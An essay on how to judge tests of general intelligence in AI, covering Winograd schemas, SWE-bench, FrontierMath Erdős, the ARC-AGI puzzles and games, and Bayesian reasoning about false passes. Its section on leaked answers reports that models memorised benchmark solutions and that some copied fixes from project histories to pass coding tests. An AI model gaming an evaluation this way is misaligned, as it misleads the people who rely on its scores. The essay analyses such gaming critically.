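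### Winograd schemas

In the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big", readers understand that "it" means the trophy. If "small" replaces "big", "it" means the suitcase. In 2010, Hector Levesque proposed using pairs of sentences like these to test machines. He called them Winograd schemas after the computer scientist Terry Winograd, who had used such a pair in his doctoral thesis.

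A program sees one sentence from each pair, picked at random, so any clue that both sentences share, such as which noun is nearer to the pronoun, works only half the time. Levesque and colleagues also tried to exclude pairs that word associations give away. For example, a sentence in which a racecar passes a school bus because "it" was going so fast is unsuitable, because "racecar" and "fast" often appear together. They claimed that doing better than guessing requires working out what is going on in the sentence. Their strongest claim was that anything that answers a series of these questions correctly is very probably thinking in the full sense, but they settled for saying that it would be doing something we would call thinking in a person. They expected success to come from programs with explicit knowledge of space, time, emotions and so on, but they allowed any method.

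The test remained hard for programs for several years. Six entered a contest in 2016, and the best got 58% on a preliminary round of pronoun questions. In 2019, the best accuracy on a standard set of 273 schema sentences rose from 72.5% in May to 90.1% in November, against about 95% for people. The successful programs were language models trained on huge amounts of text and then, in most cases, on sentences resembling the test. Vid Kocijan was a graduate student when he built the first one that did much better than chance. The researcher Ed Hovy had predicted in 2011 that a smart graduate student with the right resources could probably do it. That same year Hofstadter, who had changed his mind since 1979 about what such a success would mean, warned one of the test's designers that engineers would find clever tricks for this one type of sentence without solving the problem of understanding.

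Some of the sentences were easier than they looked. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the speaker has to get "it" repaired. Word association favors the roof, because people talk about repairing roofs much more often than trees. One group of researchers found 37 such sentences among the 273. But a program that got all 37 right and guessed the rest would score only about 57%, so this simple word association can't explain scores of 90%. Another group attributed the high scores to lenient scoring, leftover clues in the sentences, and knowledge leaked from the training text. When they corrected for these, scores fell significantly. Kocijan and colleagues, who include two of the test's designers, conclude that the test was easy to mark but not an adequate test of common sense.

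Kocijan and colleagues seem right about the programs of 2019. Nobody thinks those programs were generally intelligent, so the false-pass rate was high and the schemas failed as a test of general intelligence. But the technique that solved them, training ever larger networks on text, was much less narrow than Deep Blue's. It also led to chatbots that can write programs, explain jokes and do many other things. Kocijan and colleagues were writing about the systems of 2022 and earlier.

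### How to estimate the false-pass rate

Hofstadter and Levesque both started from what a task seemed to require, which turned out to be a poor guide. A better first step is to run very simple programs on the test, such as one that guesses, one that always gives the most common answer, and one that counts which words appear together. If any of them passes, the false-pass rate is close to 1 and testing can stop. If they all fail, the rate is only slightly lower, because they cover only the crudest methods. In 2018, language models did no better than always giving the most common answer on one version of the Winograd test, and a year later one of them scored 89%. Testers also have to allow for luck when a test is short and many programs try it. If ten programs answer the 273 Winograd sentences by tossing a coin, the chance that at least one scores above 55% is more than one in three.

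A second check is to alter the questions in ways that shouldn't matter, such as changing the names or the order of the answers. A large drop in the program's score suggests that it relied on some accident of the original wording. People should take the altered test too, in case the changes made it harder. A tester can also count a pair of schema sentences as solved only if the program gets both right, which cuts a guesser's expected score from 50% to 25%.

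Suppose a generally intelligent system that has passed Ben's easier test would keep its score on altered questions 95% of the time, and any other system that has passed would do so 20% of the time. If the machine keeps its score, Ben multiplies the odds of the system claim by 0.95/0.2, or 4.75, and the claim's probability rises from 0.14 to 0.43. If the score collapses, he multiplies the odds by 0.05/0.8, and the probability falls to 0.01. That is lower than the 0.05 he started with, so a pass followed by a collapse is evidence against the claim.

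Limiting a program's computing power is a way to detect brute force. Kasparov could consider perhaps a few positions a second, and Deep Blue would have played terribly under the same restriction. The false-pass rate is lower if a program keeps its score when it can no longer try out huge numbers of possibilities, and higher if the score depends on an enormous search. Newell and Simon thought that avoiding such searches was the main task of intelligence. Block doubted that this could be part of the definition, because people may not avoid the explosion of possibilities either, but only put it off for long enough. Recalling a memorised answer also takes hardly any computing power, so passing with little computing power is impressive only if the program hasn't seen the answers.

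Sometimes the easiest way to judge this is to look at how the system solves the problem. Block describes a man, Jones, who plays two grandmasters at once, with Black against one and White against the other. He plays each grandmaster's moves against the other, so he always scores one point out of two. That is an excellent result, and he needs to know almost nothing about chess to get it. Anyone who watched both boards would see this within a few moves, and would then raise their estimate of the false-pass rate for this way of testing players to nearly 1.

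Inspecting a neural network is much harder than watching Jones, since its method is spread over billions of numbers. Testers can ask it to explain its answers, but Kocijan and colleagues report that models that solved Winograd schemas often could not pick the correct explanation from a list. Such a failure raises the rate, while a good explanation lowers it only a little, because a system might give an explanation that played no part in reaching its answer. Copying, looking up answers, and using rules that fit only this test should worry a tester, but an unfamiliar method is not a bad sign in itself. Block imagines Martians who write for our journals and enjoy our films but process information very differently, and he thinks it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent for that.

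The most direct check is to give the same system unrelated tasks, without letting anyone rebuild or retrain it. A program trained on pronouns may use the fact that small things fit into big ones to decide what "it" refers to, but be unable to use that fact for anything else. If a system fails at everything but the original test, it almost certainly passed that test without general intelligence. The more tasks it does well on that its developers didn't prepare it for, the less likely it is to be relying on a narrow method, although it could still be using a large collection of them.

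### Leaked answers and faulty tests

These checks are of little use if the system was trained on the answers. Modern language models learn from a large part of the public internet, so a published test and its solutions can end up in the training text. The model then has something like Block's table, but small enough to store on a real computer.

SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, shows how this can happen even to a carefully made test. Each problem comes from a real bug that volunteers fixed in a public software project. The model gets a description of the bug and the code from before the fix, and passes if its own fix satisfies automatic checks that it can't see. In 2024 OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 such problems and kept the best 500. Companies then used the score to advertise their models, and the record reached 80.9%.

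In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of the company's models had not solved consistently in 64 tries. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5%, the automatic checks required details that the description didn't mention, such as a particular name for a new function, and so rejected repairs that worked. In 18.8%, the checks tested for extra features that nobody had asked for. The remaining faulty problems had other kinds of faults.

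That makes about 82 faulty problems among the 500, so a good programmer who had never seen the answers would struggle to get much above 84%. A model that solves one of these problems was probably trained on information about its solution. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required an option called "edit_only", which the problem description didn't specify, and the model's written reasoning showed that it had learned about the option from the software's release notes.

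OpenAI also had one model question three others (its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash) to find out what they had memorized. For some problems, each could reproduce the original repair or the exact wording of the description. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a problem's reference number. This shows that all three had been trained on part of the test, but not how much of their scores came from memorization.

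Leaked answers raise the denominator of the Bayes factor, the probability that a system without general intelligence passes. Checks that reject correct repairs lower the numerator, the probability that a generally intelligent system passes. Both faults reduce the factor, and it may well be below 1 on a problem that is nearly impossible without the leaked answer. A pass on such a problem is almost entirely evidence that the system memorized the answer.

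OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, and withdrew the recommendation later in 2026. The best models' scores on its 731 public problems had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that a review by AI agents under human supervision found 200 of the problems broken, and a separate review by engineers found 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% are broken. Even on the lower count, only 73% of the problems were sound, so a model that scored 80.3% must have passed some broken ones. It could have passed some of these without copying, because one common fault was that the checks tested too little and accepted incomplete repairs. But The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the test because some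 models copied repairs from the projects' records of past changes.

### Problems that nobody had solved

A test can avoid leaked answers by asking questions to which nobody knows the answer, but it is then hard to mark. Epoch AI, a research institute, tried to solve this problem with FrontierMath Erdős, published in September 2026. The test consists of 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or took an interest in. All were open in August 2026. The mathematician Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems, chose them from the 652 that were still unsolved. He wanted problems whose solution, if found by a person, would deserve a paper in a high-level journal.

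To pass, a system has to prove or disprove a conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. This nearly eliminates marking errors, but a system that finds a correct argument may fail because it can't translate the argument into Lean. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, gave each of five models one attempt per conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. The models had no internet access but could consult 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 conjectures, or 3%. The other four models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, resolved none.

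With bigger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra resolved five, at a total cost of more than $220,000. One was a question Erdős asked in 1931, when he was 18. It concerns sets of n different whole numbers in which no two selections have the same sum. The powers of two (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on) have this property. Erdős suspected that the largest number in such a set must always be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra proved him wrong by showing that, for any fraction, however small, there is a set whose largest number is less than that fraction of 2ⁿ.

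Others have solved more since then. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a page that tracks the results, counted 17 solved conjectures by 29 October 2026, including some solved by people. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs that month. The count doesn't show how often the systems succeed. Adamczewski and Bloom complain that companies usually announce what their systems solved but not what they tried, what it cost or how much mathematicians helped. The solutions may also end up in the training text of later models, which would then need to be tested on the conjectures that are still unsolved.

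Since no complete answer existed, Astra can't have remembered one. It also resolved one conjecture in all six attempts, apparently using three different arguments, which doesn't look like recall. But an unsolved problem may need only a small, overlooked change to a known method. Bloom says this was true of many of the easier Erdős problems that AI systems solved earlier. He chose these 68 partly to avoid such problems, but he and Adamczewski admit they can't be certain that this worked. Mathematicians will need time to work out how new the ideas in the proofs are.

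A system could be brilliant at mathematics and still be narrow. It can check each proof immediately with the proof assistant Lean, so it can fail thousands of times in private and submit only what works. Hardly any office job offers such a check. Mathematics is also only one of the ten abilities in the profile that Hendrycks and colleagues use, and solving problems posed by others is only part of mathematics. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds that discovering what to prove is often much harder than proving it.

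Astra, however, is a general-purpose model, not a specialised theorem prover. It also writes software and has been tested on ARC Prize's puzzles. Its performance on those other tasks, not its proofs, makes it much less narrow than Deep Blue. If a program that could do nothing else had found the same five proofs, the proofs would be just as good, but nobody would call the program generally intelligent.

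The Bayes factor also depends on how likely an AGI is to pass the test. The Erdős test probably had a low false-pass rate in August 2026, since four of the best models available solved nothing, but most people would solve nothing either. If AGI means having the breadth of a well-educated adult, an AGI would usually fail, though it might do better than the adult if it could read thousands of papers in 72 hours. If it had a 2% chance of resolving one of these conjectures and other systems had a 1% chance, the Bayes factor would be only 2, less than for Ben's easier test. Winograd schemas had the opposite weakness, since nearly everybody could solve them but so could a program trained on pronouns. Chollet designed the ARC-AGI puzzles to avoid both weaknesses.

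## The ARC-AGI puzzles from 2019 to 2026

Chollet wanted puzzles that ordinary people could solve but nobody could prepare for. In a typical one, the solver might see three pairs of grids. The first grid of each pair has several blue shapes on a black background. In the second, the shapes that enclose a hole are red and the rest are still blue. The solver then gets a new grid of blue shapes and has to produce the matching grid, with the right colour in every cell. No text explains the rule, and the next puzzle has a different one. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026), the puzzles use ten colours and grids of up to 30 by 30 cells, usually give about three example pairs, and allow two attempts at an answer. Two people who tried the hidden puzzles of the first version scored 97% and 98%.

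### Chollet's theory

The puzzles came with a theory. In "On the Measure of Intelligence" (2019), Chollet argued that developers can buy skill not only with training data but also by building their own knowledge into a program, as Deep Blue's engineers did with their scoring formula. He therefore proposed to measure how much skill a system gets out of what it is given. Leaving out some refinements, his formula is:

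intelligence = average over tasks of [generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)]

The system has to reach a set level of skill at each task in some range. Priors are the share of the solution the system had before it started learning. Experience is the amount of new and relevant information it received while learning. Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that does not follow from the simplest program that handles all the training examples. Suppose two programs become equally good at a task with a difficulty of 0.6. The first had priors of 0.1 and experience of 0.2, so its score is 0.6/(0.1 + 0.2) = 2. The second had priors of 0.5 and experience of 0.7, so its score is 0.6/(0.5 + 0.7) = 0.5.

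Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly, because Chollet defines them by the length of the shortest program for a task, and no general method can find that program. The puzzles are a practical substitute. Solving them takes only core knowledge, so people and machines should start out roughly equal, and three examples provide very little experience. But a puzzle score measures only skill, not how much knowledge or training the developers added before the test.

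### From program search to o3

The first contest, in 2020, attracted 913 teams. The winning program solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by what the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) calls brute-force program search. The programmer had written a library of simple operations, such as rotating a grid or cutting out an object. The program tried a huge number of sequences of these operations, kept those that turned every example input into the right output, and applied them to the new grid. A library of 150 operations allows more than three million sequences of three, which a computer can check quite quickly.

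Nobody thought this program was generally intelligent. Its author supplied its knowledge of shapes, and it could only solve grid puzzles. Other entries solved some puzzles that it missed, and ARC Prize later found that all the 2020 entries combined had solved about half of the hidden puzzles, so the methods of the time could already solve about half the test. Language models did not help at first. According to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), developers made them more than 10,000 times larger between 2020 and early 2024, but the best score by any method was still only about 34%.

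In June 2024, within a week of ARC Prize's launch, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reached about 50% on the public evaluation puzzles with OpenAI's GPT-4o. When people simply asked GPT-4o for the answers, it got fewer than one in ten right. Greenblatt had it write programs instead:

1. He gave the model each puzzle as a picture and as text, along with worked examples of how to reason about such puzzles.
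2. The model wrote thousands of short programs, each a guess at the rule.
3. His software ran every program on the example pairs, and the model tried to repair the most promising failures.
4. The software submitted the most common answers from the programs that fitted the examples.

This took about 8,000 programs per puzzle. GPT-4o's guesses were far better than random chains of operations, so the model contributed something that the 2020 winner lacked. But people don't need thousands of guesses to solve these puzzles. Greenblatt found that doubling the number of programs added about three percentage points. At that rate, going from 50% to the 85% required for ARC Prize's Grand Prize would take about 3,000 times as many programs. His method scored 43% on ARC Prize's semi-private puzzles, which are unpublished but go to companies when ARC Prize tests their models.

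The best entries in the 2024 contest used test-time training. This method takes a network already trained on many puzzles and trains it a little more on the puzzle it has to solve, usually with extra examples made by rotating or recolouring the given ones. One such entry scored 53.5% on the hidden puzzles. A team called MindsAI scored 55.5% but did not publish its method, although the prize rules required it to.

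In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on the semi-private puzzles at a cost of about $20 each. OpenAI had trained o3 to reason at length before answering and had included most of the public training puzzles in its training. With 172 times as much computing power, o3 scored 87.5%, which would come to more than $3,000 per puzzle if the cost rose in proportion. A person would solve one for a few dollars.

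Chollet called this a genuine breakthrough and accepted that o3 could adapt to tasks it had not met before. He denied that it was AGI, because it still failed some puzzles that people found very easy, and he expected it to score below 30% on the next version of the test. Chollet and colleagues quote him as saying that AGI will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for regular humans but hard for AI.

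It was hard to say what o3's score meant for the false-pass rate. Deep Blue was easy to classify because it could only play chess, but o3 could also write software and solve mathematics problems. The economist Tyler Cowen called it AGI a few months later, though few people agreed. To everyone else, o3 had passed the test without having general intelligence. But its method was not narrow in the usual sense, so a high score was probably still evidence of some ability to handle new problems.

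### ARC-AGI-2 and the methods of 2025

ARC Prize released a second version in March 2025. The format was the same, but the rules had more steps and depended more on context. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, people took about 300 seconds on average to solve a puzzle, compared with 30 for the first version. ARC Prize (2025) announced that at least two people had solved every puzzle, that ordinary language models scored 0%, and that the reasoning systems then on sale scored in single digits. By May the best result was about 3%, so Chollet's prediction was right by a wide margin.

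Some of the most informative results that year came from very small programs. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model has 7 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), while large language models have hundreds of billions. It starts with a draft answer and a set of working notes, both stored as numbers. It updates the notes several times using the puzzle and the draft, then updates the draft using the notes, and repeats this cycle up to 16 times. It scored 45% on the first version of the puzzles and 8% on the second.

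CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, is smaller still, with 76,000 parameters. It starts from random numbers for every puzzle and trains on that puzzle alone. It searches for the shortest description of the examples, on the principle that a short description has probably captured the rule. With about 20 minutes per puzzle on a gaming graphics card, it scored 20% on the first version and 4% on the second. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes another small network, which he trained from scratch in an hour and a half on one graphics card. It scored 7% on the second version.

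These programs can only do grid puzzles, so a score of 45% on the first version is very weak evidence of general intelligence. CompressARC has almost no experience, so if grid puzzles were the only tasks, Chollet's formula might rate it above a language model trained on most of the internet. CompressARC rates badly only because the formula averages over a range of tasks, and a range wide enough to be called general would include many that it can't attempt.

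Chollet and colleagues consider the "refinement loop" the main theme of 2025. A program produces an answer, gets some feedback on what is wrong, and tries the same puzzle again, many times over. One contestant, Jeremy Berman, had a language model write rules in plain English and generated new ones from those that worked best. Eric Pang did much the same with computer code, keeping useful pieces for later puzzles. The company Poetiq built a loop around Google's Gemini 3 Pro that raised its score on the second version from 31% to 54% and its cost per puzzle from 81 cents to $31. These loops were made for the puzzles, so some of the credit for the scores belongs to their designers. A loop also needs a way to check answers, which the example pairs provide but few problems outside puzzles, mathematics and programming do.

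By July 2026, models could score over 90% on ARC-AGI-2 without a special loop, up from 3% 14 months earlier. ARC Prize's *Results* lists OpenAI's GPT-5.6 at 92.5% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 90.4%.

ARC Prize already doubted that such scores reflected only reasoning. The models receive each grid as rows of digits, and when ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model correctly wrote in its reasoning that 3 was green and 6 was magenta, though the instructions had not mentioned colours or ARC. The model must have learned the colours from ARC material in its training data. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could go much further by having a model invent and solve new puzzles, checking the solutions with a program, and training the model on the reasoning that worked. After millions of rounds, almost every hidden puzzle would resemble something the model had practised on. ARC Prize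 believes that something like this happened, intentionally or not.

The colours are only modest evidence for that belief. They show that Gemini 3 had seen ARC puzzles, which have been public since 2019, but not that it had practised on millions of imitations. Chollet and colleagues admit that they can't tell how much the effect contributed to the scores. If it contributed a lot, developers had produced the skill by giving the model more experience, as Chollet's theory warns, and a score of 90% was weaker evidence than it looked.

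### The design of ARC-AGI-3

The third version, released in March 2026, consists of 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts, so fast reflexes don't help. The player isn't told what the keys do or what counts as winning, and has to find out by experimenting. Each game has several levels, and the later ones combine things learned in the earlier ones.

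The designers tried to prevent narrow methods from succeeding. They rejected games whose levels a random player could win more than once in 10,000 tries, though they allowed some luck on the first level, which works as a tutorial. To check that two games were different enough, they asked whether one program that solved both could be less than half the combined length of two separate solutions. If so, the games probably had too much in common. They published only 25 games, which they deliberately made easier than the hidden ones and different from them. Another 55 are semi-private, for testing companies' models, and the last 55 are fully private.

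ARC Prize tested the games on members of the public in San Francisco, who received at least $115 for a 90-minute session and $5 for each game they completed. *ARC-AGI-3* reports 486 participants, while ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports 458, possibly because it leaves out people who made little effort. Ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize considered it for the test only if at least two of them completed every level. The claim that humans can solve 100% of the games is based on this rule and doesn't mean that a typical person can. OpenAI later estimated from the records that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

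The score depends on how many actions a player needs, compared with people who were also seeing the game for the first time. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the machine takes a, the level score is:

(h/a)²

A machine that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for that level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Taking fewer actions than people earns only a small bonus, and later levels count for more. The scoring counts actions because of Chollet's theory. Every action gives the player some experience of the game, so a player who needs fewer actions has learned more from less experience.

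This makes low scores easy to misread. To save money, ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the baseline number of actions on a level. A model that finished every level just inside that limit would score 4%. Scores also depend on the choice of baseline. ARC Prize first compared machines with the second-best human player on each level, which critics considered too demanding. By April it had switched to the median of those who completed the level.

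At the release, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest at 0.50%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 0.40%, GPT-5.4 at 0.20% and Grok 4.20 at 0.10%.

Some much simpler programs had done better on a small preview in 2025. The winner, StochasticGoose, was a small neural network that learned which actions would change the picture and tried those. It scored 12.58% on three hidden games. *ARC-AGI-3* describes it as exploring as many actions as possible in the hope of finding a winning combination by chance. So a narrow method could make some progress on the test, though nobody had shown one that could score close to 100% on games its designers had not seen.

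### What a harness can add

Most of the intelligence behind a result can be in the harness. To demonstrate this, ARC Prize published a harness that scores 100% on all 25 public games by replaying recordings of human players. It is a small working version of Block's conversation machine, which takes its replies from stored conversations.

In a less extreme case, researchers at Duke University built a harness that let a model run code to search its own history of moves. They designed it using three of the public games, and ARC Prize then tried it with Claude Opus 4.6 on others. The harness raised the model's score from 0% to 97.1% in a variant of one game, but in another the model scored 0% with and without it. ARC Prize concluded that its format was not what held the models back, and that hand-built strategies that work on familiar games may be useless on unfamiliar ones. For its official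 scores, it decided to give every model the same short instructions and no tools.

Those scores rose quickly in July 2026, when GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% and, about two weeks later, Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) then argued that the official harness had put its model at a disadvantage. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model could see its past moves and a few brief notes, but not the plans behind those moves. It also dropped the oldest part of the game's record once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI's own products keep the private reasoning and, when a conversation gets too long, replace the older part with a summary, which OpenAI calls compaction. With both settings on, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth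 as much text.

The headline of The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* repeats a comparison that isn't quite fair, because Sol was tested on the public games and Opus 5 got its 30% on the semi-private games, which are harder. With the official harness, Sol had scored 13.3% on the public games but only 7.8% on the semi-private ones. Sol's own scores on the public games with different harnesses can be compared, however, and they show that much of its trouble came from forgetting.

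Chollet responded with a rule that excludes harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark" or containing knowledge of its format. The rule allows general settings that nobody developed for ARC-AGI-3 and that every customer can use, provided the report states the settings and the cost. Different companies' models may therefore run under different settings. By this rule OpenAI's two settings are fair, and the replay harness clearly isn't. TNW reports that Nvidia built a harness with which Opus 5 cleared every level. Whether that result is evidence of Opus 5's general ability depends on how much the harness's builders knew about the games.

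### GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, ARC Prize published results for two harnesses. In the Standard harness, the model decides which notes to write, and only those notes carry over to later moves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the private reasoning and uses compaction. ARC Prize tested both on the semi-private games at several levels of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before acting. Four of the six levels are shown here:

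| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% for $26,098 | 98.6% for $17,332 |
| High | 54.8% for $40,705 | 99.9% for $18,817 |
| Low | 17.5% for $38,166 | 98.0% for $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% for $49,791 | 96.7% for $23,457 |

The amount of reasoning hardly matters with the Provider Adapter but matters a lot with the Standard harness, where, oddly, no reasoning does better than a little. This may be because a model without private reasoning has to put its thoughts in its notes, where it can still read them later.

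Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. TNW points out that these scores come from different harnesses and that the like-for-like comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%. That is still an eightfold rise in two months. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* notes that an early draft of OpenAI's announcement gave 98.6% rather than the published 99.9%. This discrepancy seems unimportant, since both numbers are in ARC Prize's table and OpenAI apparently replaced the result at maximum effort with the best result.

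Live Science describes the Provider Adapter as proprietary and unavailable to rival developers, while TNW says it uses documented features that any developer can call. Both may be right, since anyone can use these features with OpenAI's models but a competitor can't add them to its own. Chollet's rule requires only that the features be available to every customer.

ARC Prize defends the Standard harness as a fair way to compare companies, and says that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The first reason is good, but the second is more doubtful, because people who played these games remembered what they had been thinking a moment earlier. Somebody who lost every thought after each move and had only their own notes would probably do much worse without being any less intelligent. The 99.9% figure therefore seems the better measure of what Astra can do, because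 neither added feature contains any knowledge of the games.

In its notes, Astra invented a compact shorthand to record where objects were, how they affected each other and which moves should come next. One line gave the turn number, the player's position, the direction it was facing and that it was carrying nothing. In a separate test that let Astra write code, it built tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it started with a program for finding routes, added rules for combat, then modelled the guards' patrols and checked its predictions against what happened. This looks much more like working out rules than like StochasticGoose's lucky search.

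At the release, ARC Prize had said that a perfect score would not prove AGI. Before the result, it had also expected people to keep using fewer actions than AI, since an AI that solved a game might need to explore far more than a person. But with the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and on average 51.7% fewer per level. ARC Prize acknowledged that its prediction was wrong and now thinks that once a leading model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do.

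But a player may need few actions either because it learns quickly or because it has already played many similar games. Chollet's formula treats these cases very differently because it counts practice on similar games as experience, while the action count covers only the experience Astra gained during the test. ARC Prize made the hidden games unlike the public ones, and its rules aim to discount systems specially prepared for the test, but outsiders can't inspect everything that went into Astra's training.

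Astra was also much more expensive than a person. The run that scored 99.9% cost about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they tried, plus the bonus for finishing. The cost matters to anyone who wants to replace workers, but it matters less for Chollet's definition, which is about learning from little experience and doesn't include the cost of computing.

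### What ARC Prize and OpenAI concluded

OpenAI called Astra's evaluation results "state-of-the-art". Live Science quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as saying at the launch that when people look back and ask when AGI was created, the answer will be around this time, and perhaps this model.

In OpenAI's announcement, ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, praised Astra as the best model his organisation had tested and a real step up in how efficiently a model learns to deal with new environments. ARC Prize called the result meaningful progress towards generalisation, but declined to call Astra AGI because the games are small and closed. The same action always has the same effect, every level has a fixed goal, and nothing in them is as open-ended as the real world. This is compatible with Knoop's position that the evidence for AGI was still missing, which leaves open whether Astra has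 general intelligence.

By the more definite standard Chollet stated in December 2024, AGI hasn't arrived as long as somebody can still invent a task that is easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. ARC-AGI-3 was such a task in March 2026 but no longer was by September. ARC Prize says it is considering how to test recursive self-improvement (AI systems that improve themselves) and open-ended innovation. Neither is easy for ordinary people, so a machine could fail such tests and still meet Chollet's 2024 standard.

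The company Artificial Analysis tested Astra on other tasks. On the company's index of general ability, Astra scored 61, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol. It did better than Sol on some component tests, such as long pieces of office work, and worse on others, including customer support for banks and scientific programming. The company rebuilt the index with harder tasks soon afterwards. The index and ARC-AGI-3 measure different things, so a flat score on one doesn't cancel out an eightfold rise on the other. But if Astra had suddenly become much better at learning in general, it would be surprising for the gain to appear so clearly in puzzle games and not at all in the average across other tasks.

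### Results since October 2026

Other models soon caught up. ARC Prize lists Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 97.46% on ARC-AGI-3 in October. In November it added Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100.00%. The list omits the harness used for each score, but its figure for GPT-6 is 99.95%, evidently the better of that model's two results. The later scores may also depend on the companies' own memory features.

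The same list shows how little a good score on the older puzzles guarantees:

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury 3 Preview | 88.5% | 61.8% | 0.17% |
| Muse Spark Open | 89.0% | 57.5% | 0.42% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| GPT-5.6 | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.78% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 98.5% | 91.3% | 97.46% |

Nine of the models tested since July 2026 scored above 85% on ARC-AGI-1 and below 10% on ARC-AGI-3. Some of them might do better on ARC-AGI-3 with a harness that helped them remember, as GPT-5.6 did. Even so, models can now reach 85%, once the score needed for a Grand Prize, while failing almost completely at ARC-AGI-3's games, which ordinary people learn in a few minutes. If AGI includes the ability to learn such games, ARC-AGI-1 now has a high false-pass rate.

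The false-pass rate of ARC-AGI-3 is harder to estimate. The programs that everybody agrees are narrow have done badly on hidden games, which suggests a low rate. The best known score among them is StochasticGoose's 12.58% on the preview. The systems that score above 95% are all general-purpose models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Someone who is sure that none of these models is an AGI will count each as a false pass and conclude that the test is easy to pass without general intelligence, but anyone who thinks they may be AGIs can't count them that way and will give their scores much more weight.

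## Doubting the test or changing the belief

Someone who counts every high score on ARC-AGI-3 as a false pass is using a belief about machines to judge a test that was supposed to check that belief. This is logically consistent, because a pass contradicts the belief that computers can't be generally intelligent only when combined with a second belief, that the test requires general intelligence. If a computer passes, at least one of the two beliefs must be wrong, but the score doesn't show which.

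### Duhem's problem

The physicist Pierre Duhem described this predicament in 1906. To derive a prediction from a theory, a physicist also has to make assumptions, for instance about the instruments or which disturbances are small enough to ignore. Philosophers call these auxiliary hypotheses. When a prediction fails, the error could be in the theory or in any of the auxiliary hypotheses. Duhem wrote of the experiment that "where this error lies is just what it does not tell us" (quoted in Mayo 1996, *Duhem, Kuhn, and Bayes*).

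Blaming an auxiliary assumption is sometimes correct. In the 1840s Uranus was not where Newton's theory said it should be. Some astronomers blamed the assumption that they knew all the planets, and in 1846 they found Neptune close to its calculated position. Mercury also strayed from its predicted path, so astronomers proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan. Nobody ever found it, and in 1915 Einstein explained Mercury's orbit with a new theory of gravity. Gershman (2019) notes that psychologists commonly regard rescuing a theory this way as a flaw in human reasoning, but that it can also lead to discoveries, as it did with Neptune.

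Suppose a computer passes a test of general intelligence. Beforehand, Emma gave a probability of 0.95 to the claim that no computer can be generally intelligent, and 0.6 to the claim that the test is valid, meaning that only a generally intelligent system can pass it. She treated the two claims as independent. If both are true, the computer can't pass. If the test is invalid, she thought any computer had a 0.2 chance of passing. If the test is valid and computers can be generally intelligent, she gave this computer a 0.05 chance, because she thought it probably wasn't generally intelligent.

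| Can a computer be generally intelligent? | Is the test valid? | Before | Chance of a pass | Product | After a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | 0.57 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No | No | 0.38 | 0.2 | 0.076 | 0.93 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.0015 | 0.02 |
| Yes | No | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.004 | 0.05 |

Emma's probability that AGI is impossible falls only from 0.95 to 0.93, while her probability that the test is valid falls from 0.6 to 0.02. Given her starting numbers, Bayes's rule requires her to keep her belief and dismiss the test.

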